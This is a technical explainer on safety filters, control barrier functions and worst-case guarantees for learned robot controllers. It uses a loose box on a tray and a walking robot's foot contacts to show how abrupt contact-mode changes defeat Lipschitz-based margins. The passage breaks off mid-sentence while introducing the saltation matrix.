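# Safety margins and worst-case guarantees for learned controllers whose dynamics can change abruptly

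## Learned controllers, safety margins and contact modes

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a machine into commands for its motors. In a learned controller, the numbers in that rule, or in the model of the machine it relies on, are fitted to data or simulation. Walking robots are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program runs thousands of simulated copies of the robot in parallel, scores how each one moves, and adjusts a neural network to raise the score. The network then controls the real robot, often without further training. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, did this with the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. It reached 2.0 m/s and tracked commanded speeds about as well as it does under its built-in controller.

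Engineers commonly make such a controller safe in two ways. A safety margin is a distance deliberately kept from some limit. A worst-case guarantee is a proof that a requirement holds for every parameter value and disturbance in a stated set, called the uncertainty set. Both reduce nominal performance, which is how well the controller does its task when conditions match the design. Both also tend to assume that if friction, mass or stiffness differs slightly from its design value, the machine will behave only slightly differently. This assumption works well in most of engineering, but it can fail where objects touch. For example, when a box that was sticking to a surface starts to slide, different equations govern its motion. A change of conditions that brings in different equations, or sharply different parameters, is called a regime change.

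### The safe set and the safety filter

A designer must first specify which states of the system are acceptable. The state x is the list of numbers, mostly positions and speeds, that fully describes the system's condition at one moment. The designer picks a function h and accepts the states where h(x) is at least 0, which form the safe set. For a box on a tray with 10 cm of bare tray behind it, h could be the remaining room, which is 10 cm minus the distance the box has slid back.

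That choice of h is a little too simple, because a state can seem safe when failure is already unavoidable. A fast car one metre from a wall has not hit it yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, therefore require that from every state in a safe set, some permitted command can keep the system inside the set. In their example of a small vehicle on a race track, the largest set with this property shrinks inward from the track's edges as speed rises. For the sliding box, h would likewise have to subtract the distance the box needs to stop.

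A safety filter is a layer between the learned controller and the motors. At every time step, it checks whether the controller's proposed command satisfies a safety condition. If so, the filter passes the command on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest command that satisfies the condition. Much of the filter's appeal is that using it doesn't require understanding the neural network.

One widely used condition comes from control barrier functions (CBFs), functions h whose rate of decrease the controller must limit. For a system that moves in discrete time steps, *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives it in this form, here with the letter a for the constant:

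h(next state) ≥ (1 − a) h(state), with 0 < a ≤ 1.

With a = 0.2 and 10 cm of room, the next step must leave at least 8 cm, the one after that at least 6.4 cm. A smaller a slows the approach to the edge, and a = 1 lets the system reach the edge in a single step. Two lines show why h stays nonnegative if it starts so:

h(x₁) ≥ (1 − a) h(x₀), then h(x₂) ≥ (1 − a) h(x₁) ≥ (1 − a)² h(x₀), and after k steps h(xₖ) ≥ (1 − a)ᵏ h(x₀).

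Neither 1 − a nor h(x₀) is negative, so the right-hand side is never negative, and neither is h(xₖ).

*Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) contains the same induction for a more general rate of decrease. It also shows that a system starting outside the safe set converges back towards the set if the system satisfies the condition from then on.

The argument requires the condition to be feasible, meaning that at least one permitted command satisfies it at every state the system visits. It also requires the inequality to hold for the real next state, but a filter has only the next state that its model predicts. Robust forms of the condition add an allowance for a bounded error. Wang and colleagues also warn that a physical machine keeps moving between time steps, when the discrete condition does not apply.

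### Contact modes

Two rigid bodies are either apart or touching at any point where they could meet, and if they touch, they either stick or slide. The contact mode specifies which of these states holds at every such point. Two rules determine the mode, and *ContactNets* (Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, 2020) presents both as the common core of robot simulators.

The complementarity rule concerns the gap between the bodies and the normal force, the push that each exerts on the other at right angles to the surface. Neither can be negative, and their product is zero:

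gap ≥ 0, normal force ≥ 0, gap × normal force = 0.

The gap between two objects and the contact force between them are never both positive. For example, a table exerts no contact force on a cup held 1 mm above it.

Coulomb's friction limit caps the sideways force that friction can supply at the static friction coefficient times the normal force. Below that limit, friction takes whatever value stops the surfaces from slipping. Once they slip, friction opposes the motion with a force equal to the sliding coefficient times the normal force. For many dry surfaces, the sliding coefficient is lower than the static one. Pfrommer and colleagues simplify by using a single coefficient for both, which matters a good deal in the tray example below.

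The mode boundary is the set of states, inputs and parameter values at which the mode changes. A hybrid system evolves continuously within a mode but can also switch modes or jump in state. A landing foot does both, since it makes contact and its velocity drops to zero almost at once. The number of possible modes grows quickly with the number of contacts. In *Keep it Upright*, Heins and Schoellig (2023) balanced seven cups on a robot's tray and modelled them with 28 contact points. Three possibilities per point give about 23 trillion combinations, though geometry rules out most of them. They avoided the problem by planning only motions that keep every contact sticking.

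Learned controllers now routinely work at these boundaries. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, survey insertion, grinding, massage, cutting and box pushing, and warn that a single smooth safety function often becomes invalid when the mode changes. Hidaka, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026), in *Learning a Whole-Body Pivot-Walking Gait for Heavy-Box Transport with a Humanoid*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk a 14.9 kg box forward by rocking it from one bottom corner to the other, with no programmed schedule of contacts. On hardware, the box advanced more than 1 m in all five trials, but each trial ended within 12 to 22 seconds, when the robot's tilt passed a safety threshold, the controller cut out and the robot collapsed. The team had not logged joint data and could not say why the tilt grew. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyTray*,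 had the same model of robot carry loose objects on a tray. In simulation, with friction and mass varied at random, their best version kept the object upright and on the tray in 96.9% of runs, and in 74.6% when random forces pushed the object. They show the real robot successfully carrying a water-filled wine glass and several other objects, but do not report how many attempts succeeded or failed. Neither paper reports enough hardware trials to estimate a failure rate.

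### A loose box on a tray

A stripped-down version of the tray task is enough to show what a mode boundary does to a margin. A tray carries a loose box 1 m in a straight line, from rest to rest. It accelerates at a constant rate for the first half metre and brakes at the same rate for the second. Only friction moves the box. To keep up with a tray that accelerates at A, a box of mass m needs a force mA, and static friction can supply at most (static friction) × mg, where g is 9.8 m/s². The mass cancels, so the box sticks as long as

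A ≤ (static friction) × g.

The design coefficient of static friction is 0.5, which limits acceleration to 4.9 m/s². The controller uses 80% of that, 3.92 m/s². The tray covers the first half metre in √(2 × 0.5 / 3.92) = 0.505 s, and the whole trip takes about 0.1 s longer than at the full limit.

Suppose the true coefficient of static friction is 0.41, 18% below the design value. The real limit is then 4.02 m/s², which is still above 3.92 m/s², so the box does not move.

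If the coefficient of static friction is instead 0.39, and that of sliding friction is 0.25, the real limit on the tray's acceleration is 3.82 m/s², so the box slips as soon as the tray starts. Sliding friction then accelerates the box forward at only 0.25 × 9.8 = 2.45 m/s². In 0.505 s the tray travels 50 cm and the box travels ½ × 2.45 × 0.505² = 0.31 m, or 31 cm, so the box has slid back about 19 cm on the tray when braking starts. The box is then moving at 1.24 m/s and the tray at 1.98 m/s, so the box slips another 4 cm before the tray slows to its speed. At its furthest, the box is about 23 cm from its starting place on the tray.

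In a model with a single coefficient, the box's friction does not drop when it starts to slide. Below 0.40, the slide at the start of braking is 50 cm × (1 − sliding friction / 0.40) both for this box and for one whose friction drops, but their sliding friction differs.

| True static friction | Slide if sliding friction is 0.25 | Slide if sliding friction equals static |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
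| 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.39 | 19 cm | 1.3 cm |
| 0.37 | 19 cm | 3.8 cm |

The last column shows nearly smooth drift. It has a corner at 0.40, but a small error in friction gives a small slide, and a slightly larger error a slightly larger slide, so an engineer who saw 1.3 cm would have some warning before 3.8 cm. The middle column gives no warning, because tests at 0.50, 0.45 and 0.41 all return zero, and fitting a curve to those points would not predict 19 cm.

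A Lipschitz constant bounds how much an output can change per unit change of input. In the last column, the slide changes by at most 1.25 cm for each 0.01 change in friction. In the middle column, the slide differs by 19 cm between friction values just above and just below 0.40, however close those values are, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists. The size of the jump depends on the gap between the two friction coefficients. This example assumes a sliding friction of 0.25, and a value of 0.35 would reduce the jump to about 6 cm.

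### Margin on the outcome, margin to the mode boundary

The 80% rule is a margin to the mode boundary. It keeps the tray's acceleration 0.98 m/s² below the design slip limit, so it tolerates a true static friction coefficient as low as 0.40. A margin on the outcome would instead be room for the box to slide, such as 5 cm of bare tray behind it.

If friction did not drop when the box started sliding, those 5 cm of room would protect it down to a static friction of about 0.36. But friction drops to 0.25, so a box that slips needs 23 cm, and neither 5 cm nor 15 cm protects it. Extra room helps only if there is enough for the whole slide, whereas any extra distance from the slip limit widens the range of friction over which the box does not slip.

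A CBF filter alone does not avoid this problem. Let h be the remaining room, starting at 10 cm, and suppose the filter's model uses the design friction of 0.5. The model predicts that the box will stick when the tray accelerates at 3.92 m/s², so the predicted h stays at 10 cm, the CBF condition holds, and the filter passes the command unchanged. With true friction at 0.39, the box accelerates backwards relative to the tray at 3.92 − 2.45 = 1.47 m/s² and uses up the 10 cm in 0.37 s. Measuring the slide would help only once the box is already moving.

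Both quantities appear in the hardware work on robot waiters. *Robust Nonprehensile Object Transportation with Uncertain Inertial Parameters* (2024) calls the conditions that keep an object in the sticking mode "sticking constraints", and mentions planning with a deliberately low friction coefficient as one way to handle uncertain friction. In the 2023 experiments, Heins and Schoellig tried two such margins to the mode boundary. One planner used 90% of the measured coefficient. The other assumed zero friction wherever the arrangement of objects allowed it, and tilted the tray to compensate. They then judged each run by an outcome, the greatest distance the object moved on the tray. In a further test with the zero-friction planner, they threw a ball at the robot 20 times while it balanced a bottle. The bottle moved 32 mm or less in 19 of the throws, and tipped over and fell in the other.

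On a real robot, objects can slide at commanded accelerations well below the calculated slip limit. In *Robotic Nonprehensile Object Transportation with a Hanging Tray*, Heins and Schoellig (2026) also tested a tray held rigidly by the gripper, for comparison. They measured friction coefficients of 0.34 for a cup and 0.22 for a bottle, which put the slip limits at about 3.3 and 2.2 m/s². The commanded acceleration was only 0.5 or 1 m/s², less than half of either limit, but the objects slid more than 20 mm in every combination. Heins and Schoellig attribute this to vibration and other effects outside the model.

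## State the guarantee and the assumptions behind it

Anyone who wants to check a safety guarantee needs to know four things: the requirement, the uncertainty set, the time span, and whether the requirement holds always or only with a stated probability. For the box on the tray, a complete guarantee would be:

*The box never slides back more than 10 cm, for any static friction coefficient from 0.41 to 0.60 and any sliding coefficient of at least 0.25, provided the tray accelerates exactly as commanded, during one 1.01-second trip, without exception.*

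The guarantee holds at the commanded 3.92 m/s² because the box does not slip at accelerations below 4.02 m/s² when static friction is 0.41, the lowest value in the assumed range. If the range starts at 0.39 instead, the guarantee fails and the box can slide 23 cm. The guarantee also depends on the proviso about the tray, which excludes vibration. Heins and Schoellig attributed the sliding on their rigidly held tray partly to vibration.

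*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that the design only encourages, for example by penalising violations. A robot that was only penalised in training for dropping its load has no guarantee against dropping it, even if it rarely does.

A probability also needs a time span, because a small chance of failure per step can become a large one over a run. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) aims to limit the chance that the CBF condition fails at any one time step. If that chance were 1% at every step, independently, a controller running at 100 steps per second would violate the condition at least once in the first second with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A violation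 doesn't always take the system out of the safe set, because h can fall faster than the condition allows and still be positive.

Readers can also easily miss whether the unknown parameter may change during the time span. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (Liu, Alan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the true parameter is an unknown constant within a known set. A guarantee with this assumption can cover a robot that stays on either a dry or a wet floor without covering one that walks from the dry floor onto the wet one.

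### One command for every parameter value

The CBF condition in its basic form uses a single predicted next state. The robust CBF condition requires one command that works for the whole uncertainty set. With p for the unknown parameters, the filter must find a command u such that

h(next state under u and p) ≥ (1 − a) h(state), for every p in the set.

The filter has no access to the true p, so it can't choose a different command for each value. The condition is infeasible when no single command is safe for all values of p, which can happen even if each value allows some safe command.

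A range of friction values contains infinitely many p, so a filter cannot check them one by one. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the range with a finite bank of candidate models. At each step, the filter discards the candidates that predicted recent motion badly and enforces the CBF condition for all the rest. The candidates can differ as sharply as the designer likes, so the method needs no Lipschitz constant in p. Its guarantee does require that the bank always contain a model whose prediction of h is at least as pessimistic as the truth, that the filter not discard that model, and that a permitted command exist. AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that a loose enough tolerance for discarding models will keep the right one, but they choose the tolerance by experiment.

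The proof needs one more condition when a command takes more than one step to affect h. It then also uses intermediate functions, which combine the present h with the values that the model predicts for later steps. Those predictions depend on the parameter, so a regime change can alter an intermediate function while the state stays the same. A simpler quantity, a car's distance to a wall minus its braking distance, shows the effect. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a wall 10 m away. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, it needs 6.4 m to stop, which leaves 3.6 m. If the road turns to ice with a coefficient of 0.3, the car needs 17 m, and the result drops to −7 m before the car has moved. The proof assumes that a regime change never makes an intermediate function negative in this way, because no command given after the change could undo it.

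### Worst-case reachability

A robust CBF filter starts from a given h. Reachability analysis computes the safe set, by treating control as a game against the model's errors. The controller tries to keep the system as far as possible from failure, and an imaginary opponent picks the worst error in the uncertainty set. Let l(x) be the distance from failure, negative inside the failure set. In discrete time steps, the calculation starts with V = l at the end of the time span and works backwards:

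V(x, now) = the smaller of l(x) and max over u of min over errors of V(next state, next step).

If V is positive at the start, the controller can avoid failure for the whole time span, whatever the opponent does. V accounts for the distance needed to stop, unlike the simple h for the sliding box.

*Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Wang, Borquez and Bansal, 2024) applies the continuous-time version to a learned model and tests it on a simulated pendulum and a small wheeled robot. The result assumes that the dynamics are Lipschitz in the state, which rules out a velocity that drops to zero on impact, and that the model's true error lies inside the assumed set at every state. Wang, Borquez and Bansal obtain that set by training several neural networks on the system's motion and taking a multiple of the spread between their predictions, a method they call a heuristic.

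This heuristic can fail when friction changes. The networks predict motion from the state and the command, and friction is not among their inputs. If the floor becomes slippery after training, the networks make the same predictions as before, so their spread stays small even though the true error becomes large.

### The usual margin

Most robust filters avoid checking every parameter value by adding a margin to the condition for one estimated value. Suppose the true parameter is within D of the estimate, and h at the next step changes by at most L per unit of parameter error. Then, for any command,

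h(true next state) ≥ h(predicted next state) − L × D.

If the filter requires

h(predicted next state) ≥ (1 − a) h(state) + L × D,

the two lines together give h(true next state) ≥ (1 − a) h(state), which is the original condition. Tightening by L × D is therefore enough.

The same argument covers other errors. Liu and colleagues handle disturbances by tightening the condition by L times the largest disturbance, where L now bounds the change in h per unit change of state. For a learned model of contact, *Learning to Nudge* (Jin, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) derives a margin of L times the largest error in an object's predicted position and tilt. Its experiments simulate a robot arm pushing its way between bottles without tipping any by more than 15°, with each bottle's mass and friction randomized. They compare margins set to 0.01 and 0.02, so the results do not test the formula.

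Trakas and colleagues measure the shortfall directly instead of bounding L and D. After each step, their method records how far the observed h fell below the predicted h. If the shortfall never exceeds the margin, the proof above still holds. To test a candidate margin, the method keeps a running score that starts at 1. In their example, a step within the margin multiplies the score by 1.05 and a step beyond it by 0.55. The method accepts the margin once the score reaches 20, which takes 62 steps if none exceeds the margin. If the risk of exceeding the margin were 10% or more at every step, the score would have at most a 5% chance of reaching 20.

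This evidence comes from past steps, so it may not reveal an abrupt change. A box on a tray could stick for 62 steps and start to slide on the 63rd, and the risk of exceeding a small margin would then jump from almost zero to almost one. The method adds a buffer for increases in risk, but the designer must know how large an increase to allow for. The method also starts from a large fallback margin that the designer already knows to be safe. On the tray, that margin would have to cover the slide.

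### When a mode boundary lies inside the uncertainty set

The tray example illustrates how a jump affects L × D. If friction does not drop, the box's maximum sliding distance changes by at most about 1.3 cm for each 0.01 change in friction near the slip limit. If an engineer estimates static friction as 0.42, to within 0.03, the margin is 1.3 × 3 = 3.9 cm. The box slides 1.3 cm at worst, so the margin is safe but a little wasteful.

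With sliding friction of 0.25, the box slides 23 cm as soon as static friction is below 0.40, which is the mode boundary at this acceleration. Suppose L still bounds the change in h on each side of the boundary, and crossing it changes h by J. Getting from the estimate to the boundary and from the boundary to the true value changes h by at most L × D in total, so the complete margin is

J + L × D.

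More accurate measurement reduces L × D. It does nothing to J until the uncertainty set no longer contains the boundary.

| Range known to contain static friction | L × D, if friction does not drop | Room the box needs if sliding friction is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 to 0.45 | 3.9 cm | 23 cm |
| 0.398 to 0.406 | 0.5 cm | 23 cm |
| 0.401 to 0.403 | 0.1 cm | 0 |

Estimating L from samples can hide the problem. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a simple way to estimate the dynamics' Lipschitz constant from many pairs of sampled states, and notes that the result is a lower bound. On the tray, friction samples between 0.41 and 0.60 would give an estimate of zero. If one sample in a pair were below 0.40 and the other above it, the estimate would grow as the two got closer together.

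A better learned model doesn't solve this either. Jin and colleagues point out that their margin shrinks in proportion to the model's error, but a continuous model can't make that error arbitrarily small where the true next state jumps. The model has only one value at the boundary, so its error just to one side of the boundary is at least half the jump.

The size of J also depends on the time span. In a single 10 ms step, the slipping box moves only 0.07 mm, and the 23 cm builds up because the command stays the same. A filter that allowed for slipping at every step could therefore use a small margin per step, as long as its h subtracted the distance needed to stop the slide. An impact leaves no time for such a correction, because a landing foot loses its velocity within one step.

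Alternatively, the designer can choose commands that keep the boundary outside the uncertainty set. For friction between 0.39 and 0.45, the tray can accelerate at up to 0.39 × 9.8 = 3.82 m/s² without the box slipping. The trip then takes 0.013 s longer, and the box needs no room to slide, whatever its sliding friction. This is usually much better than adding 23 cm of tray, but the designer has to know where the boundary is.

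### A true bound that is no use

Some guarantees bound the whole trajectory instead of one step. They rest on Gronwall's inequality, which limits how fast a real trajectory can separate from a predicted one. Let s be the distance between the two states, K the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, and E the largest error in the model's predicted rate of change. The separation then satisfies

s′ ≤ K s + E.

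Multiplying by exp(−Kt) and rearranging gives (s exp(−Kt))′ ≤ E exp(−Kt). Integrating from 0 to t gives

s(t) ≤ s(0) exp(Kt) + (E / K)(exp(Kt) − 1).

For slow dynamics this works well. With K = 2 per second, an initial error grows by at most 22% in 0.1 s.

For a 1 kg mass pressed against a surface that acts as a spring with a stiffness of 10⁴ N/m, K depends on how position and velocity are scaled against each other. The best scaling gives the square root of stiffness over mass, which is 100 per second, so the factor over 0.05 s is e⁵, or about 150. At a stiffness of 10⁶ N/m, K is 1,000 per second and the factor over the same time is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, which gives a bound of roughly half a light-year for an initial error of one micrometre.

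The bound is correct, but it is far larger than the actual error and too large for any designer to use as a safety margin. While the mass stays in contact, the difference between two trajectories obeys the same spring equation as the mass, so it oscillates without growing. With the same scaling, the true factor is 1, and damping makes it smaller. Gronwall's inequality gives a much larger factor because it uses only the strength of the spring and ignores its direction. It gives the same bound for a spring that pulls two trajectories together as for an unstable system that drives them apart exponentially.

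Engineers do use stiffnesses this high. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) models a wall and a ceiling with a contact stiffness of 10⁶ N/m, although a heavier machine has a lower rate than a 1 kg mass. Its filter's bound on velocity error is 0.0192 rad/s, which is 1.2 times the largest error measured. A designer can use that bound, but it is not a proven worst case, and a contact unlike those measured could produce a larger error.

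Exponential growth takes many steps to cause serious harm, but a jump can cause it in one. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) describe both effects in imitation learning, where a network learns to copy an expert controller's actions. They prove that small copying errors can reduce the reward by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even when the dynamics and the expert are Lipschitz. They also give a one-step example in which the reward is minus the squared copying error up to some threshold and a large negative constant beyond it. With a threshold of 0.1 and a constant of −100, increasing the error from 0.09 to 0.11 lowers the reward from −0.008 to −100, while the training loss, half the squared error, rises only from 0.004 to 0.006. Block and colleagues offer this example as a model of discontinuities such as those from contact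 forces.

In the paper's main experiment, networks copied an expert that controlled a simulated two-legged walker. Networks a single training update apart had almost the same training loss, but their total reward over 1,000 steps varied widely. Averaging the network's weights over many updates greatly reduced this variation. On the cliff, averaging helps by keeping the copying error below the threshold, much as a margin to the mode boundary would. The experiment does not separate the effect of contact from ordinary instability, but the paper mentions an independent check on a simulated quadcopter with smooth dynamics, where the problem was benign.

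### ADAPT and the assumption of smoothness

*ADAPT* (Harrison, Garg and colleagues, 2017) gave an early guarantee for moving a learned controller from simulation to a different system. The learned controller first runs in the simulator and produces a reference trajectory. On the target system, a second controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and steers back towards the reference. The guarantee is that the true state stays at every step inside a tube, a bounded region around the reference.

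The proof assumes that the simulator's dynamics are twice continuously differentiable and that all the mismatch lies in a bounded set. Harrison and colleagues write that the smoothness of the mismatch is "fundamental" to their guarantees, and they leave discontinuous dynamics such as contact to future work. A designer who tried to count a jump as part of the bounded mismatch would need a tube wide enough to contain it. The theorem doesn't give the tube's dimensions, so it is not enough on its own to show that a robot will clear an obstacle. Harrison and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a car and a two-link arm, neither of which had to make or break contact.

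Later methods handle contact by changing the assumption. AL-Sunni and colleagues list contact and terrain friction among the regime changes that their bank of models can represent, and they require an adequate bank instead of smoothness in the parameter. *Safety-Critical Control for Smoothed Implicit Contact Dynamics* (2026) uses a smoothed version of the contact equations, so a guarantee for real contact must also account for the difference between the two. *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025) keeps a tool's contact force within limits in simulation, but its guarantee excludes initial contact because the controllers start only once the tool is touching the surface and the force is already acceptable. Certificates for mode switches use separate conditions for each mode and require a description of the modes and the switches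 between them.

Current work on systems without contact also still relies on Lipschitz assumptions. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) uses Lipschitz bounds to convert an adaptive controller's tracking error into a margin on h. This is reasonable for a system that stays in one mode.

### Questions to ask of a claimed guarantee

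- What must stay true? "The box slides less than 10 cm" and "the box does not slide" need different margins.
- Which parameters and disturbances does the uncertainty set contain, and did its limits come from physics, from measurements or from the spread of several networks?
- Can any command that the controller is allowed to give put a mode boundary inside that set? If so, how large is the jump, and does the margin cover it?
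- Can the parameter change during the run, or does the proof treat it as an unknown constant?
- If the proof uses a Lipschitz constant, did someone derive it or estimate it from samples? Were there samples on both sides of every mode boundary?
- If the guarantee is a probability, does it apply to one step or to the whole run, and does it still hold after conditions change?
- Does a permitted command exist at every state the system can reach, or does the proof assume one?
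- What is the bound in centimetres or newtons, and is there that much room on the real machine?

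## Find the parameter values at which the contact mode changes

For the box on the tray, one line of algebra gives the mode boundary. Other machines take more work, but the procedure is the same:

1. List the contact modes in the planned motion, and the modes the machine could enter by mistake.
2. For each contact, write the condition that would end its current mode.
3. Solve for the parameter value at which the planned motion just meets that condition.
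4. Rank the boundaries by their distance from the design value and by how much the outcome changes beyond them.

For a single contact, step 2 involves only four conditions. Kong, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Saltation Matrices*, derive them for rigid bodies with friction:

| Change of mode | Condition | What jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Apart to touching | The gap closes to zero | Velocity |
| Touching to apart | The normal force falls to zero | Nothing, if the commands stay the same |
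| Sticking to sliding | The force needed to prevent slipping reaches static friction × normal force | Friction force, unless the static and sliding coefficients are equal |
| Sliding to sticking | The sliding speed falls to zero, and static friction can hold the contact | Friction force |

Suppose a walking robot takes one step. Its standing foot presses on the floor with 300 N and pushes backwards with up to 135 N, so it slips if the coefficient of static friction is below 135/300 = 0.45. Halfway through the step, the swinging foot dips to 5 mm above the floor. At the end, its commanded path continues to 20 mm below the planned floor level, so it still lands if the floor is slightly lower than planned. The uncertainties below are assumed.

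| Unplanned change | Parameter | Design value | Boundary | Uncertainty | Distance ÷ uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging foot clips the floor | Floor height at mid-step | 0 | +5 mm | ±10 mm | 0.5 |
| Standing foot slips | Static friction | 0.60 | 0.45 | ±0.10 | 1.5 |
| Swinging foot does not land | Floor height at the landing point | 0 | −20 mm | ±10 mm | 2 |

Dividing the distance to each boundary by the uncertainty makes millimetres comparable with friction coefficients. A result below 1 means the boundary is inside the uncertainty set, so the designer must deal with the clipped floor first. The missed landing is the furthest away but probably does the most harm, because the leg then carries no weight. If the ±10 mm is only a guess, the designer should check the missed landing before the slip.

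### Solving for the boundary

Some boundaries have a formula. Goodman and Simpson (2026), in *Grazing bifurcations of linear impact oscillators in the zero damping limit*, study a block on a spring, shaken by a periodic force next to a wall. Let A be the size of the force, scaled so that a steady force of 1 would just push the block to the wall. Let ω be the forcing frequency divided by the natural frequency, and ζ the damping ratio. The steady vibration first touches the wall when

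A = √((1 − ω²)² + 4ζ²ω²).

With ζ = 0.02 and ω = 0.854, the boundary is at A = 0.273. A design with A = 0.25 could therefore tolerate a 9% increase in force, but the block reaches the wall if the frequency rises by only 1.6%. A force 5% too large and a frequency 1% too high together cause contact, although neither would alone. A designer who varies one parameter at a time can therefore overestimate the distance to the boundary.

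If no formula gives these values, the designer can simulate the planned motion at several parameter values and record the smallest gap or the least spare friction during each run. Bisection then finds the value at which that minimum reaches zero. After an unplanned switch, the calculation has to restart from the new mode because the rest of the plan no longer describes the motion.

### From sticking to sliding

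When a foot starts to slip, the friction force drops by the normal force times the difference between the static and sliding coefficients. If the robot's standing foot carries a normal force of 300 N and the coefficients are 0.45 and 0.35, friction falls from 135 N to 105 N, and the unbalanced 30 N accelerates the foot backwards. The foot's acceleration changes abruptly, but its velocity is continuous.

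A lighter load on the standing foot can also make it slip. If the foot presses down with 200 N instead of 300 N, it needs a friction coefficient of 135/200 = 0.675, which is more than the design floor provides, so it slips. The designer should therefore solve the slip condition for the load on the foot as well as for friction.

Kong and colleagues suggest assuming equal coefficients at the boundary when that suits the contact, because calculations with unequal ones are very sensitive to errors in the friction model. One way they mention to do this is Stribeck friction, in which the coefficient depends on sliding speed. It removes the jump in force when slipping begins, but if friction then falls steeply as the object speeds up, the slide can be nearly as long as with a jump.

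### Contact made or lost

When a foot lands at 0.5 m/s without bouncing, its vertical velocity jumps to zero. If the floor is 5 mm lower than planned, the foot lands 10 ms late. During those 10 ms, the planned velocity is zero but the foot is still moving at 0.5 m/s, so a controller that compares planned and actual velocity at each instant reacts to a large error that disappears once the foot lands.

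Kong and colleagues describe a remedy called reference spreading, in which the designer extends the pre-impact plan past the planned impact and the post-impact plan back before it. The controller then follows whichever extended plan matches the actual contact mode. This works because the foot still lands if the floor is slightly lower than planned, only later.

If the floor is more than 20 mm low, the foot doesn't land at all. Just before that limit, the foot is almost at rest when it touches, because its commanded path is about to end. At the edge of a stair, by contrast, a foot a millimetre too far forward can miss at full speed, and the outcome changes abruptly.

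Losing contact is usually less abrupt than making contact. The normal force falls continuously to zero as a foot lifts off, so it doesn't jump when contact ends.

### Grazing

Grazing occurs when a moving object touches a surface just as its speed towards the surface reaches zero. *Resonant grazing bifurcations revisited* (Simpson and Ghosh, 2026) describes it as the division between an impact and a near miss. The swinging foot grazes the floor if the floor is exactly 5 mm higher than planned.

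Suppose the foot's downward motion slows at a constant rate a, and let d be the overshoot, the distance by which the foot would have passed below the surface if nothing had been there. If the foot reaches the surface at speed v, it would need a further time v/a to stop. In that time it would travel

d = v(v/a) − ½a(v/a)² = v²/(2a).

Solving for the impact speed gives

v = √(2ad).

Simpson and Ghosh prove the same relation between overshoot and impact speed, up to smaller terms, for a general class of oscillators whose deceleration need not be constant. With a = 10 m/s², the first touch looks like this:

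| Overshoot | Impact speed | Extra speed per extra mm of overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 0.14 m/s | 0.07 m/s |
| 0.1 mm | 0.045 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| 0.01 mm | 0.014 m/s | 0.71 m/s |
| 0 | 0 | Infinite |

The impact speed is continuous but has no finite Lipschitz constant, so a margin of L × D fails here too. The square-root law gives a bound instead, though reducing the maximum overshoot by a factor of 100 reduces the bound on speed only by a factor of 10. If the floor is at most 10 mm high and the clearance is 5 mm, the overshoot is at most 5 mm and the impact speed is at most 0.32 m/s.

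A single light touch may do little harm, but a machine that repeats its motion can amplify the effect at every cycle. In the early 1990s Nordmark derived a map from the state at one cycle to the state at the next. Kundu and Banerjee (2015) recount in *Singularity in the discrete-time model of impacting mechanical systems* that this map is linear for cycles without an impact and has a square-root term for cycles with one, so its slope is infinite at first touch. Goodman and Simpson explain that, as a result, any new repeating motion with a very light impact is normally unstable, and chaos often follows.

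At certain frequencies, the square-root term cancels after one or more cycles. Simpson and Ghosh use this to explain laboratory experiments in which a shaken mass settled into a regular motion shortly after grazing, with one impact every two forcing cycles. The mass grazed at a scaled frequency of about 0.8, and their formula gives 0.7998 for one of these special frequencies. The range of regular behaviour can be narrow. In Goodman and Simpson's simulations without damping, lowering the frequency slightly from most of these special values produced a stable repeating motion, while raising it produced apparent chaos.

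Noise also has a larger effect near grazing. Simpson, Hogan and Kuske (2012), in *Stochastic Regular Grazing Bifurcations*, found that the spread of outcomes can be proportional to the square root of the noise. Reducing the noise by a factor of 100 would then reduce the spread only by a factor of 10. A softer surface does not always prevent this. According to *The influence of localised randomness on regular grazing bifurcations* (2015), an oscillator that hits a springy support still has the square-root term if the equations of motion are discontinuous at the grazing point. They would be discontinuous if the spring were already compressed when the mass reached it.

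### Carrying small errors through a switch

Engineers can calculate how an impact changes a small error, as long as the impact is not close to grazing. For example, two balls fall at 2 m/s, one 1 mm above the other, and each keeps 80% of its speed when it bounces. The lower ball hits the floor first and leaves at 1.6 m/s. When the upper ball lands 0.5 ms later, the lower one has risen 0.8 mm, so the 1 mm error in height has shrunk to 0.8 mm and changed sign.

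Their velocities also differ. During the 0.5 ms, gravity slows the rising ball to 1.5951 m/s and speeds up the falling one to 2.0049 m/s, which then rebounds at 1.6039 m/s. An error in height alone causes a velocity error of 8.8 mm/s.

For an impact speed s and a bounce that keeps a fraction e of the speed, the general result is

height error after = −e × height error before

velocity error after = (1 + e)(g/s) × height error before − e × velocity error before.

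The four coefficients in these two lines, including the zero for the effect of velocity on height, form the saltation matrix. Multiplying a small error just before a switch by this matrix gives the error once both motions have switched. For a switch whose rules do not depend on time, Kong and colleagues give the matrix as

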